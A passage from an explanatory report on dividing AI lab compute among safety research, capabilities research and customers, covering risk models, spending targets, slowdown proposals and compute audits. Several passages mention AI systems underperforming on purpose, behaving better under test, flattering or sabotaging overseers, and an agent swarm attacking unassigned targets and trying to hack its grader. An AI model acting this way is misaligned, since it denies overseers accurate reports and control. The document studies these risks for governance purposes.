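- **ε** (epsilon) measures how strongly progress responds to compute. Gan sets it at 1/2, close to the exponent of 0.45 in the formula that Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt.
- **φ(F)** (phi) measures how productive research is when the lab can use a model of capability F. It rises tenfold between the start and the end.

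With ε at 1/2, halving the capabilities share multiplies the pace by the square root of one half, or about 0.71. The lab then finishes in month 22.1 instead of month 18, a delay of 4.1 months. The delay would be 7.5 months if the lab's compute stayed constant instead of growing.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. At the starting share of 5 percent, the lab learns enough in about eight months to halve the danger from then on. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab also learns from watching its released models. Doubling the safety share therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

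Each month of using a powerful model carries some risk, and so does each increase in capability. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each increase, but it also exposes the lab to each model for more months. In Gan's central case, slowing down reduces the total risk, but it would raise the total if safety research were only a tenth as productive.

The regulator tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no level of capability can arrive more than a year late.

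### Whether customers or capabilities research should pay

Moving a unit of compute to safety from capabilities research removes 25 percent more danger than moving one from customers, because slowing capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. But taking compute from capabilities research also delays new models.

How much the delay hurts customers depends on what happens to the research chips when capabilities research ends. If all the chips can serve customers immediately, taking a unit of compute from capabilities research hurts customers 68 percent more than taking it from them directly, because they have to wait longer for those chips. That is too much harm for 25 percent more safety. If none of the chips can serve customers, taking the unit from research hurts them 6 percent less, so some safety compute should come from capabilities research as well. The break-even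 point comes when customers could use 63.5 percent of all compute after the research is finished.

Three other conditions can make capabilities research the cheaper source even if customers could use every chip:

- **Capabilities research already takes more than about 64 percent of compute.** Taking one point from a large share delays progress less than taking one from a small share.
- **Progress responds weakly to compute.** With ε below 0.31, the lab gives up little speed when it gives up chips.
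- **Customers have already given up a lot.** Once they have lost about 30 percent of their services, what remains is too valuable to take.

Gan applies the first condition to Anthropic. The company's stock-market filing implies that at most 27 percent of its compute spending went to serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent went to other uses, so on those figures Anthropic should fund more safety research by slowing capabilities research. But the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capabilities research alone could still be below 64 percent. At OpenAI, where research took about half of compute in 2025, the answer depends on how well research chips can serve customers.

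To apply this, a company would need to know how many of its research chips could serve customers and how much its progress would slow with fewer research chips. It may not have measured either, but it could learn about the slowdown by cutting one team's experiment compute for a month.

### Why safety spending should come early

In the model, the timing of safety spending matters almost as much as the amount. The table shows the probability of catastrophe under three plans when all the extra compute comes from what customers would have used. Customers lose the same amount of service under the second and third plans.

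| Safety's share of compute | If the risk at full speed is 75% | If the risk at full speed is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51% | 14% |

Early safety research protects against more of the danger, because most of the danger is still ahead. Customers also lose less by giving up part of their share of compute early, because the lab has less compute and weaker models then.

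The early period is longer than the word suggests, because progress accelerates so much that the lab is only halfway up the capability scale after 15 of the 18 months. A simpler plan that changes the budget only once gives safety 25.8 percent for roughly the first 12 months and 5 percent after that. It lowers the probability from 75 to 52 percent, nearly as much as the plan with many steps.

The weak point is the assumption that early results stay useful. Anthropic's test on Claude Sonnet 4 gives reason to doubt this, because a method that had worked on small models brought no clear gain. When Gan assumes that early knowledge loses half its protective value by the end, a constant safety share of 14.5 percent leaves the probability at 77 percent, compared with 58 percent in the central case. Fading knowledge also weakens the argument for starting early, since later research has less time to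 go out of date.

### What the probabilities rest on

None of these percentages is a forecast. The 75 percent is a judgment about a lab that goes at full speed, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The same example gives a 40 percent risk for a regulated scenario. Gan assumes a 12-month pause would lower the risk to that level and infers from this how productive safety research must be. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, safety research would be about 30 percent less productive, and the best plan would leave the risk at 58 percent instead of 51.

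Gan included the lower starting probability of 25 percent because opinions differ so much. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. The same plan lowers a starting probability of 5 percent to 2.6 percent. The plan removes about half of the accumulated danger whatever the starting point, so the fall from 75 to 51 percent is no stronger evidence for it than the fall from 25 to 14. The advice about who should pay doesn't depend on the starting probability either.

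Gan also assumes that the danger ends once models surpass top human experts, perhaps because those models help to align their successors. In a variation where the danger from models in use continues and fades only as safety knowledge grows, the probability is above 99 percent with or without the extra safety compute. A lab that expects the danger to continue therefore has little reason to be reassured by the 51 percent figure.

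### If agents speed up safety research too

In Gan's central case, better agents and more total compute speed up capabilities research but not safety research. The term φ(F) rises tenfold as models improve, which combines with the growth in compute to make capabilities progress about 28 times as fast at the end of the 18 months as at the start. Safety learning depends only on its share of compute, so a month of safety work at a given share produces as much knowledge at the end as at the start.

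So the model can't show whether agents help safety more than capabilities, because the answer is one of its assumptions. Gan does try other assumptions about safety research, while keeping the underlying danger the same. In each row below, the last column is the case where safety gets a constant 14.5 percent of compute, taken from customers.

| Assumption about safety research | Risk with 5% for safety | Risk with 14.5% for safety |
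|---|---|---|
| Central case | 75% | 58% |
| Half as productive throughout | 94% | 88% |
| 1.5 times as productive throughout | 51% | 31% |
| Speeds up as total compute grows | 59% | 35% |
| Triples in productivity over the period, with the same total at 5% | 78% | 62% |

Risk is higher in the last row than in the central case, even though productivity triples over the period. Gan held the total amount of knowledge constant at the starting share, so the row tests the effect of learning less at first and more later, not of learning more overall. The row with 1.5 times the productivity is closer to what a safety team would hope for from agents, and extra safety compute removes more danger there than in the central case.

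The advice about who should pay hardly changes if safety research is more productive. Doubling productivity from its central value moves the break-even point only from 63.5 to 65.2 percent. The advice to spend early is more sensitive, because a lab may do better to save some of its budget if agents will soon make safety research much more productive. In Gan's model, waiting can be better only if productivity rises more than 3.2-fold over the period, and even then it may not be. A tenfold rise, to match capabilities research, would exceed that threshold, but Gan's variations stop at threefold.

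Competition could also cancel part of the benefit. In the racing model, making safety research 25 percent more productive lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent. The probability would fall to 63 percent if the labs kept to their old pace, but they raise the share for capabilities research from 50 to 61 percent because each month of delay now prevents less harm.

### The call for one third

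The best-known target is much simpler. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

They gave several reasons. Only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Training bigger models often solves capabilities problems, but it would not solve the safety problems on its own. Relatively few people had worked on many of the safety problems, so more effort might bring quick progress. And without better methods, careful developers would have to accept unsafe systems or fall behind competitors willing to take more risk.

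These are good reasons to spend more than labs did in 2023, but they don't justify one third specifically. Bengio and colleagues chose that share to make safety spending comparable to capabilities spending, which is a judgment about priorities. They also define safety broadly, to include reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities and defending society against misuse, so a company could meet the target while spending much less than a third on alignment research.

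In Gan's model, giving safety a third of research compute would mean giving it 25 percent of all compute, if capabilities research stayed at 50 percent and customers got the remaining 25. By Gan's equations, keeping to that split would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 46 percent. Customers would lose about a quarter of their services, more than twice the loss the regulator allows. The plan that takes less from customers, which gives safety 25.8 percent of compute for the first year, also gives it about a third of research compute, but only for that year.

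A safety requirement would probably achieve less in a race. When Gan gives safety 25 percent of compute at all three labs and lets them choose their speed, the labs put the other 75 percent into capabilities research and leave none for customers. The probability falls only to 54 percent, rather than 46. That response is unrealistically extreme because the labs in this model earn nothing from customers along the way. But a smaller version is plausible, and is one argument for proposals to cap capabilities compute as well.

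A fixed fraction still has advantages. A lab can adopt it without estimating the value of the next study, and outsiders can understand it. If all labs adopt it, none falls behind the others by funding safety. Its main disadvantage is that it doesn't adjust to new information. Cheap agents have made some safety studies far less expensive since 2023, and a lab with too few experts to check the results could spend a third of its budget on safety and get little from the last part of that spending.

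### What society as a whole should spend

Jones asks how much a whole country should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The calculation applies equal marginal returns to national income. The country should spend until giving up another dollar of consumption hurts as much as the lower risk helps. For a spending share s, this gives

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for the risk, and a remaining life worth 180 times a year's consumption, the best level of spending is about 1.8 percent of GDP. Jones's full model, with less cautious values, gives 15.8 percent. Across many combinations of assumptions, the average is above 8 percent, and spending at least 1 percent is worthwhile in most cases. All of these results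 exclude the value of future generations.

The high answers come from the value placed on life. If a person's life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than annual US GDP per person. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

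The three sets of numbers answer different questions:

| Recommended spending | Share of what | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| At least 33% | AI research and development budgets | Safety should get about as much as capabilities |
| 14.8%, or about 26% for a year and then 5% | One lab's compute | Lowest modeled risk for a fixed loss of customer service |
| 15.8% in the central case, at least 1% in most cases | National income | Value of the lives that the spending could save |

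Jones's percentages are shares of GDP, so a lab can't use them to set its own safety share. One percent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, roughly seven times Anthropic's total annualized third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure. The size of that sum is a reason to use public money, since no lab could pay it and none would get most of the benefit.

Jones's model also shows why cheaper research can raise or lower the best budget. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the central case, the best share would be zero, because spending would remove too little risk to justify the expense. If it were ten times as effective, the best share by the same equation would be about 5 percent, a third of the central figure, because that amount would already remove nearly all the risk that money can remove.

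## Checking whether safety is gaining on capabilities

Safety gains on capabilities only if safety research speeds up by more than capabilities research does, and a larger share of spending doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a lab doubles its research compute from 100 units to 200 and raises the safety share from 6 to 9 percent. Safety research then gets 18 units, three times as many as before, and capabilities research gets 182, or 1.9 times as many. Both teams use the same agents, but the agents may not help them equally. If better agents double capabilities researchers' output per unit of compute but raise safety researchers' by only 20 percent, capabilities output rises to 3.9 times its old level and safety output to 3.6 times, even though safety's share of compute rose by half.

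Safety's share of spending can also rise without any change in the research if a lab reclassifies mixed work, such as instruction training, from capabilities to safety.

### Spillover in both directions

InstructGPT is a well-documented case of alignment research improving a product. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, more than 100 times as many.

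Spillover can also take years to appear. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that interpretability had brought the company no commercial value for about four years and was only just starting to. A lab that correctly labeled that work "safety only" in 2022 could therefore be wrong to use the same label in 2026.

Capabilities research helps safety too, most obviously by producing the agents that now look for fixes, but also by giving safety researchers models worth studying. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. Although this argument is convenient for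 a company that sells such models, it is hard to see how Chen and colleagues could have studied deception in a model that couldn't deceive.

There are few numbers for the spillover from safety research to capabilities, and one of them is an assumption. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) models a rule that gives 70 percent of a lab's compute to customers, 25 percent to safety research and 5 percent to capabilities research. It assumes that the safety research advances capabilities as much as giving capabilities research another 5 percent of the compute would, so each unit of safety compute advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capabilities compute.

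At Anthropic's safety share of about 6 percent, spillover of that size would add only about 1 percent to capabilities research. Under the proposed rule, it would double capabilities research. Spillover is therefore a minor problem while capabilities research is large, but a serious one once that research has been cut. In a related result, Gan finds that a lab loses little by committing to a fixed safety share before it knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also advances capabilities.

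### Whether agents can speed up safety more

Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at safely automating alignment research. He argues that an AI able to escape human control would probably also be able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts. So some lab is likely to have an AI that could do this research for some period before any loss of control. The lab would still have to get good work out of it safely, and the period might be short.

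The optimistic case depends on labs doing things for safety research that they would not do by default, such as giving safety teams the best agents first. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, ideally with exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring. At the past year's pace, Anthropic's models gain about 22 points on the company's capability index in nine months, roughly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale. The rule would slow that pace, so safety teams' advantage would be smaller than 22 points, but still large. The AI Futures Project would drop the exceptions if they proved too easy for companies to abuse.

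Reserved compute, like the AI Futures Project's 25 percent, is another such measure. OpenAI's 2023 promise shows the risk of relying on a reservation that nobody outside the company checks. Hobbhahn proposes building tests and monitoring before the agents are ready, so that safety teams can use each new model from its first day. Carlsmith makes a similar point about what he calls "schlep", the dull work of fitting an AI to a particular job. AIs are usually much better at tasks that somebody has worked hard to make them good at, so a lab that builds tools only for its capabilities teams will get agents that are better suited to capabilities work than to safety work.

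Commercial incentives are the first reason to doubt that this will happen. Better coding agents earn money directly, and each improvement also helps capabilities researchers, while most safety results earn nothing for years. Amodei writes that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and in Gan's racing model, labs offset part of any safety gain by going faster.

Capabilities researchers also get clearer feedback than alignment researchers, and *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* gives this as the main reason to expect capabilities research to speed up first. Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field, with few good examples to train an agent on and few experts to correct the agent's work.

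Even good agents might come too late. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* warns that rapid acceleration could arrive just as dangerous new abilities emerge and existing alignment techniques stop working. Safety researchers would then have the least time to use the most powerful agents. Carlsmith shares this worry and considers a lack of time, compute, money or staff an extremely serious way to fail, with no clever solution.

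The agents might also be untrustworthy. When people judge a colleague's research, they usually have good evidence that the colleague tried to do it well. They have less such evidence about an AI, which might flatter them, exploit the scoring, hold back its best work or sabotage the result. Anthropic's monitoring suggests that people can do little of this checking themselves. IT之家 reports that the company's after-the-fact system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and that roughly 50 of them reach a human reviewer, so other models have to handle the rest.

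The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Carlsmith, the most careful of the optimists, shares most of these doubts, and no one on either side expects safety to get ahead of capabilities if labs just hand out agents and wait. Anthropic's experiments make a large speedup plausible for work on failures that have good tests, but there is no comparable evidence yet for conceptual work.

### Slowing capabilities instead

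Slowing frontier development can raise the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress even if agents help both equally. In June 2026, Scientific American reported Anthropic's view that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research could keep up. By September, Amodei was arguing that companies should start slowing down.

Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had told it to attack and tried to hack into the system that graded it. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

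The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which Anthropic has committed to do regardless of what its rivals do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Training and technical progress would continue throughout. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if researchers used it to advance alignment. However, a delay is of little use to a safety team that has no more compute than before.

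ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the plan for outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. It lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and the White House's reluctance to lose its lead over China as obstacles. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) responds to the worry about China by citing America's roughly ninefold advantage in AI compute, which matters more as AI systems running on that compute do more of the research. Parrack considers ways this could fail, including a breakdown of export controls on chips and China pooling its compute when American companies can't.

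*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei also concedes a tension in Anthropic's strategy, which is that setting a good example works best for the leading company, but being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

Dean and Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, put numbers on what slowing down would look like. Their example moves compute out of capabilities research and into serving customers, safety research and screening for misuse:

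| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities row includes customer use that the company later trains on (2 percent before, about 1 percent after). Customers get more than twice as much compute, so a company with more demand than it can serve might earn more at first.

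This cut in compute would slow progress more as agents take over more of the research, because agents run on the same chips as the experiments. Under the formula that Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt, software progress would fall to 58 percent of its old pace if the amount of research labor stayed the same. If agents did all the work and the cut reduced their labor in proportion, the pace would fall to 30 percent.

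If safety research responds to compute in the same way, which is a guess, its pace relative to capabilities research would rise by a factor of 2.7 to 9. Without a change in compute, agents would have to speed up safety research 2.7 times as much as capabilities research to match even the lower figure.

Dean and Larsen estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI improves itself very rapidly) by about a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set lasting rules. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any detail.

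A cap also has to cover algorithm research, not just training runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that if a rule only delays training runs, researchers keep finding better algorithms. The unused ideas pile up and can cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes, or someone can steal them. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* similarly favors layered limits on companies' compute for internal research over measures such as six-month pauses in training.

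The AI Futures Project pointed out in August that even a well-designed cap, if set at a constant percentage, provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and the agents can do better safety research. The nine-month rule slows progress more at higher levels of capability. A ceiling on risk could be better still, but only if outsiders can measure the risk and resist pressure from the companies.

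### Auditing where the compute goes

A company that announces a cut in capabilities research asks its rivals to believe it. Dean and Larsen propose an audit, starting with a log of every job on the company's chips. The log records each job's purpose, who started it, the chip type and the hours used, plus the code and data for research jobs. It also links each research job to any agent that started it and to any jobs or agents it started in turn. Without those links, an auditor could see one harmless request to an agent and miss the fifty experiments that followed.

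The company then labels each job, using both AI and people. Under Dean and Larsen's strict rule for borderline research, any gain in capabilities makes a job capabilities research. Instruction training would therefore count, and some interpretability work might have to be relabeled as it became commercially useful. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but their aim is to stop anyone from making large gains in capabilities with compute labeled as something else.

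The strict rule makes the safety share harder to inflate. It also gives a company under a cap a reason to avoid safety research that also improves its products, even when that is the best safety research available.

Next, the company converts its chips to a common unit, so that an hour on a Trainium2, for example, counts as about two thirds of an hour on an H100. It also estimates how many chips were idle, including spares, machines under repair and new ones not yet in use.

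Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals as often as every two weeks, along with the conversion rates, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimate of the error. The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects it had not classified as capabilities research, chosen at random, with projects that used more compute more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute for such projects had in fact gone to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only a fiftieth had, the chance would be about 45 percent. Someone would still have to recognize from the description that the project was capabilities research.

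An outside auditor checks all this. Lifland divides the job into two parts, confirming that the visible compute is being used as the company says and confirming that no compute is hidden. Companies could cheat on the first by mislabeling work and on the second by having work done elsewhere. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic version of their audit could not withstand companies with strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that further safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent even then.

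If that means 6 percent of all compute, the audit is precise enough to confirm a large slowdown, such as a cut in capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of a lab's compute. It could not confirm a small increase in safety research, such as from 3 to 5 percent, because the error would be three times the change.

The AI Futures Project's August proposal expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, so its auditors would instead mainly check that the company had published the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used that compute for capabilities research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers might keep their newest models and methods out of any experiment they had to publish, which would make the safety results less relevant. The proposal therefore starts with a minimum safety share of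 about 5 percent and raises it only if the arrangement produces safety progress without much capabilities progress.

### Four measures to read together

In September, Anthropic proposed that labs report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their compute. Of these, only the oversight report comes close to measuring a safety result. To judge whether safety is gaining on capabilities, a budget holder also needs to know what the safety research achieves and how fast the models are changing, which takes at least four measures.

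The safety share is the easiest of these to publish. It can mislead because it measures spending, and relabeling work or doing a large training run can change it. A lab should report it as a quarterly average, using fixed definitions and listing mixed work separately.

The time from discovering a failure to having a tested fix is a more direct measure of results. It should run from the first credible report to the day a fix passes a test that the people or agents who built the fix had not seen. The average can look good because it leaves out hard failures that never get fixed. If a lab finds ten failures, fixes six within five days and leaves four open for months, its average is five days or less. Agents could lower the average further by finding and fixing hundreds of trivial problems. Publishing the number of serious failures still open after 90 days would expose both distortions.

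Running hidden tests on each new model shows whether fixes last and whether they carry over to the next generation. The tests are no longer hidden once a lab uses them to choose between versions of a model, so outside evaluators should hold them and limit how often the lab can run them. Old tests also miss new kinds of failure, and a capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. When new tests are introduced, at least one model should be run on both the old and new ones, so that evaluators can tell whether a change in the score came from the model or the test.

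Capability growth shows what safety research has to keep up with. A lab can inflate its score by tuning to the benchmarks, but a limit on how fast capabilities may grow would give it a reason to score lower. The AI Futures Project expects that some companies might make their models underperform on purpose, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks.

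OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, a model's error in predicting text, as a shared measure of capabilities. Labs would agree not to go below set levels of perplexity until they could better understand and monitor their models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one such measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives Anthropic's own figures in reply but objects to using perplexity as a limit, because it misses the abilities that models gain from reinforcement learning after pretraining and labs could easily game it. Kaplan also argues that such a limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning.

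In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much capability progress perplexity does not capture. Among openly released reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose over time at 52 percent of the pace of the best open models (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the leading labs' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

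The measures are most useful in combination. Consider an invented lab whose models improve at the two rates that Anthropic's models showed before and after October 2025:

| Measure | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share of research compute | 6% | 9% |
| Median time to a tested fix | 60 days | 40 days |
| Failure rate of the newest model on a hidden test | 4% | 4% |
| Capability growth, in index points a year | 15 | 29 |
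| Capability gained while a typical failure goes unfixed | 2.5 points | 3.2 points |

The lab's models now gain more capability in the time it takes to fix a typical failure, even though the lab could truthfully announce that it had raised its safety share by half and cut the time to a fix by a third. The newest model fails as often as the last one and can do more damage. With capabilities research going about twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, fixes have to arrive in about half the time to keep up. This lab would need to cut its median time to a fix to 31 days, or keep it at 40 and slow its models' capability gains to 22.5 points a year.
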